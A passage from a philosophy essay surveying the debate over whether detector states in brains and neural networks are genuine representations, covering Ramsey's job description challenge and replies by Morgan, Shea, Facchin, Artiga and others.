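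Ramsey has two main objections to Dretske, according to *Representation Re-construed*, by the philosopher Mikio Akagi. One is that Dretske assumes what he needs to explain. Anything with a function can malfunction, but a blocked kidney isn't wrong about anything. A malfunction is a misrepresentation only if the function is already representational, and Dretske doesn't say what makes it so.

The other objection is that Dretske wrongly assumes that if a system incorporates a part because the part carries information, then carrying information is the part's function. Ramsey uses examples to argue that a system can use the fact that C depends on F without using the information that this dependence provides.

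The best-known example is the firing pin of a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and strikes the cartridge. In a working gun, the pin moves only after a pull, so its movement indicates that the trigger was pulled. The gunsmith included the pin because it responds to the trigger and sets off the round. Both of Dretske's conditions seem to hold, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

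The gunsmith chose the firing pin because its movement depends on the trigger, and on Dretske's definition, indicating is nothing more than this kind of dependence. But the gunsmith only needed a part that would pass the effect of the pull to the cartridge. He had no use for a report that someone had pulled the trigger. Dretske needs to distinguish choosing a part for what it indicates from choosing it for what it causes, and his definition of indication doesn't provide a way to do so.

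Sprevak also mentions a spark plug, which mediates between a car's accelerator pedal and its drive shaft, but this seems to me a weaker example. Plugs spark in an idling engine when nobody is pressing the pedal, so a spark doesn't indicate that the driver is pressing it. Manufacturers fit the plugs to ignite fuel, not because of any link with the pedal. The spark plug is a kind of relay, but it doesn't clearly meet either of Dretske's conditions, so it isn't a clear counterexample to his account.

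Ramsey imagines planting a tree in his backyard where it will give shade at a particular time of day. He chooses the spot because the shadow depends on the position of the sun. So the shadow indicates the sun's position, and he exploits that fact, but he isn't using the shadow as a representation, because he only wants shade.

He could also use the tree as a sundial, working out the time from its shadow. The shadow would then represent the sun's position, although nothing about the tree or its relation to the sun would have changed. He exploits the dependence in both cases, but he exploits it for information only in the second. If Dretske's conditions hold in both cases, they can't distinguish using the tree as a sundial from using it as a parasol.

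Morgan illustrates Ramsey's point with an automatic tap. An infrared sensor enters a certain state when hands are under the spout, and this state turns on the water. The sensor's state indicates hands, at least on the looser version, and engineers installed the sensor because it responds to them. But it does the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap. If a bag falls against the handle and the water runs, nobody says that the handle has mistaken the bag for a hand, and there seems to be no more reason to say this of the sensor when a bag triggers it.

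Dretske's defenders could say that engineers gave the sensor its function, whereas the rat's state acquired its function through the rat's own learning. A trained network would then be closer to the rat than to the tap, since nobody decides what its hidden units should respond to. But Ramsey is asking what job a part does, however it came to have that job. A firing pin would work in the same way even if the gun had evolved.

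### Whether the conclusion follows

Morgan argues that Ramsey's conclusion doesn't follow even if all of his premises are true. The premises establish that responding reliably to a condition, and being used by a system for that reason, isn't enough to make a state a representation. Such a state might still be a representation because of something else that is true of it. Similarly, being a mammal isn't enough to make an animal a dog, but it doesn't follow that no mammals are dogs.

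His example comes from fruit flies, whose brains contain temperature-sensitive neurons, or thermosensors, that help them avoid extreme heat. A fly uses these neurons' dependence on temperature to stay cool, much as Ramsey uses his tree. That doesn't rule out the neurons also informing the fly about where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather forecast only to decide whether to take an umbrella still learns the chance of rain from it.

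Ramsey's conclusion also requires the premise that the theories in question give their detectors no other role that could make them representations. He can defend it by challenging his critics to name such a role. Morgan admits that he hasn't given a strong reason to think that thermosensors are representations, only shown that Ramsey's argument doesn't rule it out. And Ramsey is still right that firing at edges isn't enough to justify calling a cell an edge representation.

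That is a more modest conclusion, though, and it concerns what researchers are entitled to say rather than what brains contain. The cell might turn out to be a representation once someone finds out what the rest of the brain does with its activity. Sprevak makes much the same objection, and thinks the wider role of detectors does justify calling them representations. Similarly, a list of the texts that activate a feature in a language model can't show whether the feature is a representation.

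### Success that depends on what is indicated

Morgan also objects to premise 3. He thinks Ramsey overlooks a central part of Dretske's theory, the requirement that a system use an indicator to produce movements "whose successful outcome depends on what is being indicated". The rat's pressing meets this condition because it succeeds only if the lamp is on. The snapping of a frog's tongue also meets it, because it succeeds only if there is a bug to catch.

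The condition explains the difference between the two uses of the tree. When Ramsey sits in the shade, the leaves keep him cool by blocking the light, and he isn't using the shadow as a guide to the sun's position. But if he leaves for an appointment when the shadow reaches the wall, he will arrive on time only if the sun is where the shadow indicates. So Dretske's full theory counts the tree as a representation when Ramsey uses it as a sundial, but not when he uses it for shade. The sundial has a human reader, but the rat and the frog meet the same condition without one.

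The firing pin is harder to classify. Once it strikes, the cartridge goes off whether or not anyone pulled the trigger, so in one sense the outcome doesn't depend on what the pin indicates. But a gun that fires without a pull has failed, and a designer would say that success includes firing only on demand. Dretske's condition doesn't settle which description is right.

The tap, however, clearly meets the condition, because the water is useful only if there are hands under the spout, which is what the sensor indicates. So Morgan's objection answers one of Ramsey's counterexamples but not this one. Ramsey can say that the sensor meets every condition on Dretske's list, apart perhaps from having the right kind of history, and still does nothing that a handle doesn't do. The same is true of the fruit fly's thermosensors, if all they do is make the fly move away from heat.

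One could accept that such states are representations. Artiga calls views liberal if they count detectors as representations, and in another paper he defends a very liberal view, on which many internal states of animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations. His examples include the Venus flytrap, which closes its leaves when something touches the hairs on their inner surfaces, and the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which finds people by their heat, the carbon dioxide they give off, and compounds in their sweat. Someone who accepts representation in a flytrap is unlikely to be persuaded by the objection that, on Dretske's theory, simple mechanisms have representations too.

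Ramsey thinks this gives up too much. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* reviewed his book and defended the Dretske-style notion as probably the best basis for a full theory. In the comments, Ramsey wrote that readers had taken him for an opponent of representation when he was trying to protect the idea from "a sort of creeping deflationism" that counts almost everything as a representational system. He invited them to dispute his claim about detectors, but thought they would find it "tougher going" than they expected.

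Morgan also replies that defenders of internal maps need the same condition about success, since otherwise their theory would count the tree's shadow as a representation even when someone uses it only for shade. He concludes that detectors and map-like representations are not different kinds of thing, which would mean that Ramsey can't accept maps as representations while rejecting detectors.

### Detectors in organisms

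Akagi agrees with Ramsey that it would be absurd for a firing pin to represent a trigger, but he thinks that scientists were never using the bare receptor notion. His objection is therefore to the way premise 1 is usually understood, on which a reliable response is all that scientists have in mind when they call a state a representation. With his condition about organisms added, a state s represents a condition p if:

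- p regularly and reliably causes s, and
- s is a functional state of a behavioural mechanism that belongs to an organism.

Whether a system counts as an organism depends on how people construe it, just as they can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. To construe a system as an organism, a person must attribute goals and behaviours to it, and believe that the behaviours promote the goals and that mechanisms in the system together produce the behaviours. The system doesn't have to be alive. Akagi's example is Herbert, a 1980s robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT, avoiding obstacles and collecting soda cans. People can see Herbert as having goals, but less comfortably than they can see a frog that way, and Akagi thinks they are correspondingly less sure that Herbert's sensors represent soda cans.

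The proposal handles most of the cases well. Guns don't have goals of their own, so firing pins don't represent anything. Antibodies belong to organisms but not to the mechanisms that produce behaviour, so they are excluded too. An organism's goals also help determine what its states represent. The same cells in a frog respond to flies and to small metal pellets, but only flies are food, so it makes sense to say the cells represent flies and not "flies or pellets". An error is then a malfunction of a behavioural mechanism.

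Akagi also explains what the word "representation" is for. A cell in the visual cortex consumes glucose when it fires and also helps the animal find the edges of objects. Calling the cell an edge representation identifies its role in finding edges as what explains how it contributes to the animal's goals.

I think Ramsey has a good answer to this last point. Biologists already pick out such descriptions by talking about functions. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, and they say its function is to pump blood without calling it a representation of anything. So if "representation" only marks the description that matters for an organism's goals, it is another word for "function".

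Ramsey could also say that Akagi has changed the question. Akagi says he is describing when scientists ascribe representations, and that his account reveals more about the person ascribing them than about the system. Ramsey could accept this as a description of scientific practice and still hold that the practice is mistaken. Akagi's conditions also don't exclude relays inside organisms. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, a stretch sensor in the muscle responds and the leg kicks. The sensor seems to meet both conditions, although it works much like a firing pin. Akagi concedes that his account will admit some of the states Ramsey calls causal relays, and defends this by saying it fits how cognitive scientists talk.

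His account also doesn't explain the limits of construal, such as why people see goals in a robot that collects cans but not in a tap that provides water. Akagi says that there are psychological limits on what people can see as an organism, that these may differ from person to person, and that one should hope for more principled reasons behind them.

### What would be left of connectionism

If Ramsey is right, connectionist theories could still be true. In *Demands on a representational theory*, he says that a theory with bogus representations needs conceptual reworking because it misdescribes part of the system it explains, but that this doesn't make the whole theory false. A neuroscientist could keep her recordings of edge cells and her account of how they affect other cells, and would only have to stop saying that the cells represent edges.

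The consequences for the everyday picture of the mind would be larger. Piccinini reconstructs Ramsey's book as an argument for eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs or desires as people ordinarily understand them. Everyday explanations of behaviour assume that people have mental representations, so if connectionism is correct and has no representations in it, those explanations rest on a false assumption. Ramsey replied that he doesn't endorse connectionism and accepts only that eliminativism follows if connectionist models of this sort are correct. He noted that others might instead conclude that the models are false because eliminativism is crazy.

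Ramsey describes the change in psychology as a "revolution in reverse". Cognitive science began as a rebellion against behaviourism, which explained what animals do by their stimuli and past responses, without appeal to mental representations. Psychologists began to explain behaviour by internal symbols instead. If the newer theories contain only states that respond to inputs and pass on effects, they have returned to something like behaviourism, even if those states are still called representations.

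Tonneau thinks this depends on which behaviourism one means. Behaviourists never denied that animals have nervous systems, and Clark Hull explained behaviour partly by internal links between stimulus and response. A network of detectors fits easily into that tradition, but badly into the behaviourism found in parts of B. F. Skinner's work, which explains behaviour by an animal's past interactions with its environment and leaves the neural machinery to another science. Hull's work also raises a problem for Ramsey, however. In 1930 Hull suggested that an animal exposed to a regular sequence of events acquires an "intimate functional copy" of it, a chain of internal reactions that can run in the same order without the events. Tonneau argues that this copy meets Ramsey's own definition of a structural representation. Ramsey denies this, for reasons that Tonneau finds unclear.

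## Whether detectors differ in kind from internal maps

Ramsey accepts internal maps as representations and rejects detectors, so he needs maps to do something that detectors don't. Several philosophers deny that there is such a difference, but they disagree about whether both count as representations or neither does.

Ramsey's simplest example of an internal map, which Morgan also discusses, is an S-shaped groove inside a toy car that has to follow an S-shaped road. As the car moves forward, a rudder travels along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the car turns left where the groove bends left. The car doesn't sense the road, and stays on it because the groove and the road have the same shape.

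The groove in Ramsey's car is a structural representation, meaning an internal item whose internal relations mirror relations in its target, and which a system uses because of that mirroring. Ramsey says the car uses the groove as a stand-in for the road. Nobody inside the car has to read the groove, so the example doesn't rely on a little person in the head. At any given moment the groove only pushes a rudder, as mechanically as a firing pin, but Ramsey thinks it represents the road because the car's success depends on the match between the two shapes.

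### What it takes to share a structure

A structural representation doesn't have to look like its target. On a sea chart, darker blue may stand for deeper water. The psychologist Kenneth Craik made the same point in 1943 about Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but works like one in certain respects. In both cases, relations among the parts or states of the representation match relations in its target.

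Mathematicians call such a match a homomorphism. Take a set A with a relation R among its members, and a set B with a relation S. A function h from A to B is a homomorphism if, for all members a and a′ of A,

$$R(a, a') \Rightarrow S(h(a), h(a'))$$

The function may map several members of A to the same member of B. It is an isomorphism if it maps each member of A to a different member of B, if every member of B has a member of A mapped to it, and if S holds only where R does.

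Suppose the oil pressure in an engine is always 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 psi, and the needle of a gauge points to 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° or 80° respectively. Let R be the relation "at least as high as" between pressures, and S the relation "at least as far round as" between needle positions. A pressure of 50 psi is at least as high as one of 30 psi, and 80° is at least as far round as 40°. Whenever R holds between two pressures, S holds between their needle positions, so the function from pressures to positions is a homomorphism. It is also an isomorphism, because each pressure has its own position.

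This definition is much too easy to satisfy to be what makes something a representation. If the needle sticks at 40°, every pressure goes with the same position, and because 40° is at least as far round as itself, the broken gauge still satisfies the definition. Shea (2018) also points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a suitable relation can be made up for almost any set of objects. For example, if four macaques form a dominance hierarchy, we can pair them with a cup, a coin, a key and a stamp, and say that one object "outranks" another if its macaque dominates the other's. The objects now have the same structure as the hierarchy. In this sense, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. The survey was worthwhile because it produced a match that people could use, between distances on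 paper and distances on the ground.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further problem for theories that explain representation by resemblance. Everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. If a portrait resembles a duke, then the duke also resembles the portrait, though he doesn't represent it.

Ramsey's answer is that the ability under study settles which match counts. A theory of how a rat finds its way home is about the rat's surroundings, so the map it posits represents those surroundings and not some stars in Andromeda. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists began to study rats. He prefers an account by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, on which a system A represents a system B if:

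- A is homomorphic to B,
- causal relations establish and maintain the homomorphism, so that variations in B influence variations in A, and
- A is connected to the control of movement in a way that lets it guide behaviour towards B.

Gallistel calls this a functioning homomorphism. The stuck needle and the pebbles don't qualify, because the needle no longer varies with the pressure and the pebbles never varied with India. The causal condition also gives representation a direction, since a rat's surroundings affect its map but the map doesn't affect them.

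### Morgan's argument that they are the same thing

Morgan argues that detectors and structural representations are the same. He first argues that detectors are homomorphic to what they detect. Many of Ramsey's own examples of detectors vary with a quantity, as the metal strip in a thermostat varies with temperature, so their states correspond to its values just as an oil gauge's readings correspond to oil pressure.

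Other detectors seem to have only two states. Suppose a warning light replaces the gauge, and is on at 10 psi and off at the other four levels. If "off" counts as at least as high as "on", and each state as at least as high as itself, the light preserves "at least as high as" for every pair of pressures. For example, 50 and 10 psi become off and on, while 50 and 30 psi both become off. But the gauge distinguishes all ten pairs of different pressures, and the light distinguishes only the four that include 10 psi. Morgan therefore considers a car's oil light just as much a measuring instrument as its fuel gauge, though a less discriminating one.

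Morgan's second step is to compare the theories' remaining conditions. If reliable covariation already guarantees a homomorphism, Gallistel's first condition adds nothing to his other two, which require a causal link and a use in guiding behaviour. Dretske requires both of a detector that represents. Morgan concludes that the theories differ only in vocabulary and apply to the same things.

His main example is the circadian clock, a biochemical mechanism in almost all animals with a cycle of roughly 24 hours. Daylight keeps it in step with the Earth's rotation, and the animal uses it to time its daily behaviour. Gallistel calls it perhaps the simplest well-documented case of a functioning homomorphism, and Dretske also seems to count it as a representation on his theory. The Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors have lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a clock with a 47-hour cycle.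 This clock still helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't track anything outside the fish, so neither theory counts it as a representation.

Plants have circadian clocks too. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing this for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis* plants use their clocks to prepare a chemical defence against insects, even in the dark. Ramsey told Morgan that plant clocks might well be structural representations, since he asks only whether a system uses an internal stand-in, not whether it has a mind. Morgan takes this to show that structural representations, detectors included, may be genuine representations but are not distinctively mental. If he is right, the structure of a state can't distinguish memory or imagination from the workings of a plant.

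One might reply that detectors are very poor maps, and that poor and rich maps really do differ, as bald people differ from people with hair. Morgan agrees that they differ in degree, but says this affects how much a state can represent, not whether it represents.

He also accuses Ramsey of using two standards. Ramsey complains that detectors take no part in anything like learning or inference, yet he says the toy car "reasons" about the road, although its rudder only follows a groove. This criticism seems fair. If a rudder following a groove counts as reasoning, it is hard to see why a fruit fly's temperature-sensitive neurons shouldn't count when they steer the fly away from heat.

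The second step of the identity argument is weaker, because the toy car doesn't fit Gallistel's causal condition very well. If workmen straightened the road, the groove would stay S-shaped and the car would drive off the edge. The groove matches the road because somebody made it match, as with a printed map. Morgan could say that the maker's work is the causal relation that established the match, but a match set up once isn't covariation, which is what makes something a detector. So even if every detector shares some structure with its target, it doesn't follow that every structural representation is a detector.

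### Whether the similarity causes the success

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski replied to Morgan in 2017. They accept that detectors are structurally similar to their targets, but deny that the similarity helps the system succeed. Facchin illustrates their objection with a thermostat in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*.

Suppose a thermostat responds to three temperatures, 15, 20 and 25 degrees. Normally its metal strip gets longer as the room gets hotter. Now suppose the strip is instead longest at 20 degrees, shortest at 25 and in between at 15. The order of the lengths no longer matches the order of the temperatures. But if the thermostat is built so that each length still has the right effect on the furnace, the room will be just as comfortable. The thermostat needs each length to go with one temperature, but the order of the lengths makes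 no difference.

A map differs from a detector in that its usefulness depends on its similarity to what it represents. If a printer moves the towns around on a road map, people who plan journeys with it will choose bad routes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore define a structural representation as one whose similarity to its target is a cause of success, meaning that changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system does.

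Morgan could reply that the odd strip is still homomorphic to temperature under another relation, one that ranks the shortest length first, then the longest, then the middle one. That relation exists, but it is contrived in the same way as the one that ranks a cup above a coin. Shea offers a principled way to exclude it. He says a system can exploit a structural correspondence only if its processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states and the corresponding relation in the world matters to what the system does. The internal relation must also exist independently of how later stages react to each state. Otherwise, a look-up table that pairs each symbol with a reaction would count as using relations among the symbols. Shea thinks Gallistel's theory is too liberal for this reason.

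This excludes the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can rank the calls to match the heights of the predators. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it with the others. Honeybee dances, which indicate the direction of nectar, have a more obvious structure, since similar dances go with similar directions. Even so, Shea denies that bees exploit this correspondence, because a bee decides where to fly from a single dance and not from the relation between two.

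### Place cells

Shea's main positive example is the place cell, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Each place cell on its own is a detector. A rat could use the cell for the top right-hand corner to learn that pulling a lever there brings food, without using any relation between cells. The cells aren't laid out like a map either, since neighbouring cells don't generally correspond to neighbouring places.

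The relation that matters is co-activation. Place cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, perhaps because they fired in quick succession while the rat was exploring. When the rat is resting or asleep, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they also fire in sequences that correspond to the route it is about to take, leading to places where it has found food or seen food put down. The rat isn't in these places when the cells fire, so the cells aren't detecting its location.

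The evidence suggests that rats plan routes in this way. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that a rat runs through several sequences and follows the shortest. For example, a rat might be able to get from A to food at D either through B, or through C and then E. The cells for neighbouring places on each path are linked. The sequence A–B–D involves three cells and A–C–E–D involves four, so the rat goes through B. It makes a good choice because the links between cells match the paths between places. If each cell were just as accurate but the links ran differently, the rat would choose badly.

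Shea concludes that exploiting a structural correspondence can't be treated as a case of exploiting a correlation. He also imagines adding a new place cell that is linked to the others but isn't sensitive to the rat's location, and so has never been a detector. He thinks this cell would still represent a place because of those links, much as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a particular town because of its distance from other towns.

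The toy car can be on either side of this distinction. In an earlier version by the philosopher Robert Cummins, a pin moves along a slot in a card and steers the car. The pin starts at the right point and the turning wheels move it forward, so the car relies on distances along the card to stand in for distances along the track. Shea notes that if the car sensed its location at every moment and positioned the pin accordingly, it would no longer exploit that correspondence. The card and slot could be the same in both cars.

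In defense of detectors, Facchin replies that every detector must resemble its target in at least one way, which is timing. If the room is at 20 degrees and an hour later at 25, the thermostat's strip must be in its 20-degree state and an hour later in its 25-degree state. If its states occur in the wrong order, the furnace will go on and off at the wrong times. Likewise, vervets must give the eagle and leopard calls in the order in which the predators appear.

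This is true, but it doesn't show that similarity contributes anything beyond correlation. In the thermostat example, one can reorder the lengths while each length still goes with its own temperature. But a strip that enters its states at the wrong times no longer correlates with the room's temperature, so the similarity in timing is just the correlation described another way.

### A common fate for maps and detectors

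Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2020 that detectors and structural representations differ in degree, not in kind. Like Morgan, they hold that a detector always has some structural similarity to its target, and they infer that detectors count as representations if and only if structural representations do. They accept Shea's point that the vervets' calls, taken as a set, don't represent the heights of predators, but they claim that each call is structurally similar to its own predator.

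Facchin also thinks that maps and detectors share a fate, but concludes that both fail Ramsey's test. He takes as his target what he considers the most demanding definition available, which Gładziejewski based on four features of ordinary maps:

- The representation has a structure similar to that of its target.
- A system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
- The system can use the representation without being in causal contact with the target.
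- The system can detect when the representation is wrong.

Facchin argues that some detectors have all four features. One of his examples is a real robot that learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. Its simple networks compare the sensory states it expects with those it receives, and the mismatches drive its movements. When the robot sets off, it has no causal contact with the reward, which is in another arm of the maze.

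He also illustrates the point by designing a smoke detector. An ordinary optical detector rings when smoke scatters light onto a sensor, which closes a switch. Suppose that fires in a certain building also produce heavy toxic fumes. After a fire is out, the fumes stay near the floor, where a detector on the ceiling can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm is ringing and keeps it ringing for a while afterwards. A longer fire produces both more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes without any contact with them. If the engineer then adds a timer and a heat sensor that shut off the alarm when there is no heat, the system can correct its own false alarms.

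According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions but only works as a battery. One could accept this result and call the capacitor a simple representation. He replies that the timer and heat sensor didn't change what the capacitor does, so it would be odd if adding them had turned it into a representation. This is a good objection to making error detection the decisive condition. But his claim that the capacitor guides action by its structural similarity to the fumes depends on the argument about timing, which doesn't distinguish similarity from correlation.

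Facchin has since given up part of the argument. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, he says he was wrong to claim that detectors are structural representations of the kind that maps are. A map of Europe is a single object, and the relations between its parts match relations between places. A gauge's needle is in only one position at a time. The range of positions it could take matches the range of pressures, but no single position has the structure of its target. He thinks the participants in the debate kept changing the subject without noticing. Ramsey had been talking about computational processes that simulate something, Morgan answered with the range of states a detector can be in, and Facchin's own reply was about the order of those states in time.

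Artiga also thinks the two sides have been talking past each other. He sets out five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the last, and finds a mechanism that meets each one.

| What the system must do | A mechanism that does it |
|---|---|
| Use states whose structure corresponds to that of the target | A cricket's cell that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't |
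| Also use the relations between the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Also contain a part that is sensitive to those relations | Neurons that respond when two others fire in step, which may be how a brain registers that "yellow" and "round" belong to one object |
| Also perform several mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of its present view with a stored view of a feeding place |
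| Also work without current input from the target | A rat's place cells |

Artiga agrees with Morgan about the loosest definition, because the cricket's cell meets it. People who defend maps have usually meant something stricter, but haven't said what. He sees two difficulties for them. First, crickets and rats both rely on a structural correspondence in the loose sense, so that correspondence can't be what makes place cells such a clear case of representation. The rat's ability to use the cells for a location while it is elsewhere seems a better explanation. Second, the extra requirements don't reliably occur together in nature, so a definition that lists them all may not pick out a natural kind.

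Artiga's second difficulty matters less for Ramsey than for someone who wants a single scientific concept of representation, because place cells could meet the job description challenge even if few other things met it in the same way. The first difficulty is more serious because it suggests that Ramsey accepts maps for a reason other than their structure.

### Structure in trained networks, and how to test for its use

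Francisco Calvo Garzón and Ángel García Rodríguez replied to Ramsey in 2009 that trained networks contain structure anyway. Their argument, as Morgan reports it, relies on cluster analysis, which groups activation patterns by how close together they are. In a network trained to classify things, the distances between hidden-layer patterns reflect relations between the things.

Suppose, for example, that a layer with two units responds to a spaniel with activities of 0.9 and 0.2, to a terrier with 0.8 and 0.3, and to a trout with 0.1 and 0.9. The distance between the patterns for the two dogs is

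$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.8)^2 + (0.2-0.3)^2} \approx 0.14$$

while the distance from the spaniel's pattern to the trout's is about 1.06. The layer has put the dogs together and the fish a long way off, although each pattern taken singly only covaries with one animal.

Morgan expects Ramsey to say that such relations are merely latent in the network. He answers that what matters in a model is how it works, not whether its structure is visible at any one moment. Facchin later agrees with Ramsey that a simple three-layer classifier doesn't simulate anything, since it only assigns labels to inputs, but says that the range of its hidden states does have a structure similar to that of the things it classifies. Some other networks do seem to simulate. One of them models how the brain tracks where the eyes are pointing, using stable states of activity that lie along a line, as eye positions do.

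None of this shows that a network uses the distances. Shea makes the same point about brains, where researchers have found that similar objects produce similar patterns of activity. A brain could have this structure without comparing two patterns. The evidence is better when the task is to judge similarity. People differ in which objects they find alike, and a 2014 study found that these differences corresponded to differences in their patterns of brain activity. Shea thinks this makes it likely that they judge similarity by something like the distance between patterns.

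Artiga describes a test for whether a system uses such relations, and credits it to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and to Shea. The test is to weaken the match between the relations among a system's states and the relations in the world, while leaving each state's own correlation unchanged. If the system then does worse, this is evidence that it was using the relations.

In the cricket, the cell might fire 50 times as fast when on as when off. If an injection raised this to 100 times, but the cell was still on for ultrasound and off otherwise, the cricket would escape from bats as often as before. It isn't using the relation between the two firing rates. In the rat, the equivalent would be to swap the links of the cells for B and C while each cell kept firing in its own place. The shortest sequence would then be A–C–D. The rat would set off through C, although the only way from C to the food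 is through E, but it could still recognise the corner with the lever.

A system much simpler than a map can pass the test. The bee's link between a colour and nectar passes, because it is useful only if the two go together. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. The bees learn to link pink with nectar, and when the paint is gone they do worse than bees that learned to link nectar with the yellow of real sunflowers. So the test can show that a system uses relations among its states, but some systems that pass will be little more than two connected detectors.

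Artiga says that defenders of structure in neural networks still have to show that their networks would pass this test. In the small network above, an experimenter could swap the patterns for the terrier and the trout, and adjust the later weights so that each pattern still led to the right label. Each pattern would indicate its animal as reliably as before, but the spaniel's pattern would now be closest to the trout's. If the network still labelled all three animals correctly, it would not have been using the distances between patterns to label them. If it had also been trained to group similar animals, and now grouped the spaniel with the trout, it would have been using the distances for that task.

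## Whether a detector's use in the wider system makes it a representation

If a map counts as a representation because of what a system does with it, then a detector might count for the same reason. Ramsey leaves open whether covariation explains what a state is about, and denies only that it is enough to make the state a representation. Sprevak builds his reply on this concession, arguing that it is a mistake to expect covariation to explain both. An edge cell's covariation with edges could determine what the cell is about, while its role in explaining how the animal succeeds makes it a representation.

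Ramsey accepts maps as representations because a system reasons with them in place of the thing mapped. Sprevak sees no reason why a detector can't be such a surrogate. Neuroscientists understand edge cells and face cells as parts of a wider model of the world rather than in isolation. Someone reaching for a cup has to work out where its edges are, and she does this from activity in her visual cortex. If that activity stands in for the cup's edges, we can explain why her hand closes in the right place. Sprevak adds that researchers in every branch of cognitive science, including connectionists, explain success this way, so Ramsey can't reserve the explanation for classical theories.

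This is a good reply to a blanket verdict on detectors, because it means that nobody can tell whether a detector is a representation without looking at what happens downstream of it. But a firing pin also has a wider role, since it contributes to the gun's success, and Sprevak agrees with Ramsey that the pin meets Dretske's conditions without representing anything. So only some wider roles can make a detector a representation, and calling those roles "reasoning" doesn't identify them without an account of what it is for a group of cells to reason with something.

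### What a unit receives and what it sends

The shape-from-shading network that Morgan used against Ramsey shows how much a unit's outgoing connections matter. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) used back-propagation to train a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs came from images of simple curved surfaces, in which brightness changed gradually, and its output units had to give the surface's curvature. After training, Lehky and Sejnowski examined which patterns of light excited the hidden units, much as a physiologist would with cells.

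Morgan noted that some of the hidden units looked like edge or line detectors, although the network had learned from smooth shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a unit's function depends not only on its receptive field but also on its "projective field", the pattern of connections through which it affects later units.

Imagine two hidden units that both respond to a bright diagonal band. One excites output units for a surface that curves steeply along the diagonal, and the other excites output units for a boundary between two objects. A researcher who recorded only the hidden units' responses would label them the same way. But an error in the first would distort the network's estimate of shape, while an error in the second would make the network divide the scene in the wrong place.

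The experiment therefore supports half of Sprevak's reply. A unit's use helps determine what it contributes and probably, if it is about anything, what it is about. This doesn't show that a unit with a projective field is a representation, since a firing pin also has something like one.

### Clusters as vehicles

When we say that the wider system uses a detector, we also assume that we know which items in the network are being used. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that philosophers should be explicit about this. He proposes that in some networks the vehicles of content are clusters in the activation space of a hidden layer, rather than single units, which are the obvious candidates. A cluster is a group of nearby points, each of which is the layer's activation vector for one input.

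Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and training produces three clusters of activity, around (0.1, 0.1) for inputs of type A, (0.9, 0.1) for type B and (0.1, 0.9) for type C. An activity of 0.1 in the first unit is compatible with both A and C, and 0.1 in the second with both A and B, so neither unit alone detects A. But the position of the whole vector distinguishes A from the other two, and later units can respond to that position.

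NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English text, is a real case. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) applied two statistical methods to the patterns of activity across its hidden units to find out which regularities of pronunciation it had learned. Hierarchical clustering puts the most similar patterns into small groups and then joins similar groups into larger ones. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation. He found a good deal of structure, with the main division between vowels and consonants.

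An analyst can find clusters in almost any data, though, so something has to tie them to the workings of the network. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, an earlier thesis by Shea (2003), proposes the same kind of vehicle and sets constraints that help. States of one system that carry the same content must be physically similar. The vehicles must be identifiable by what is inside the system, even if its responses to outside samples help researchers find them. And the division into vehicles must correspond to causal processes in the mechanism. Under the last constraint, vowel patterns that lay close together but had no effects in common on later units would not form a useful vehicle.

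Many networks can classify samples that were not in their training data. Shea's main argument for giving the clusters content is that the standard explanation of this ability requires them to have it. For example, a network that has learned to label photographs as "dog" or "cat" might label a new photograph "dog". One can explain this output by listing the pixel values and the weights and doing the arithmetic. This explains why the network produced the label, but not why the label was correct, which depends on the animal that was photographed.

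The explanation in terms of clusters refers to dogs themselves. During training, photographs of dogs came to produce activation vectors in one region, and vectors in that region came to produce the label "dog". A photograph of an unfamiliar dog shares enough with the earlier ones to produce a vector in the same region, so the network labels it correctly. A look-up table of the training photographs would label those photographs equally well but couldn't label the new one.

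Ramsey could accept nearly all of this. The region covaries with dogs, the covariation extends to new photographs, and later weights use it. But he would ask what we add by saying that the region represents dogs. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) concedes that a complete causal description of such a system need not mention content. He compares such a description to a wiring diagram, which is true of the system wherever it is. The contents show how the wiring connects with the system's surroundings and with the task it performs there. In his 2018 book, he tries to specify which connections with the surroundings amount to content.

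### Tasks, and what counts as success

Shea begins from a pattern of explanation that is common in cognitive science, in which correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. His theory therefore needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the behaviour. Shea finds it in task functions. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if it meets both of these conditions:

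- S produces F robustly, in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different external circumstances.
- Evolution, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised S's production of F, or somebody designed S to produce it.

A child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile has a task function of making the parent smile. She can make the parent smile with different movements and on different occasions, and she still claps because of the smiles.

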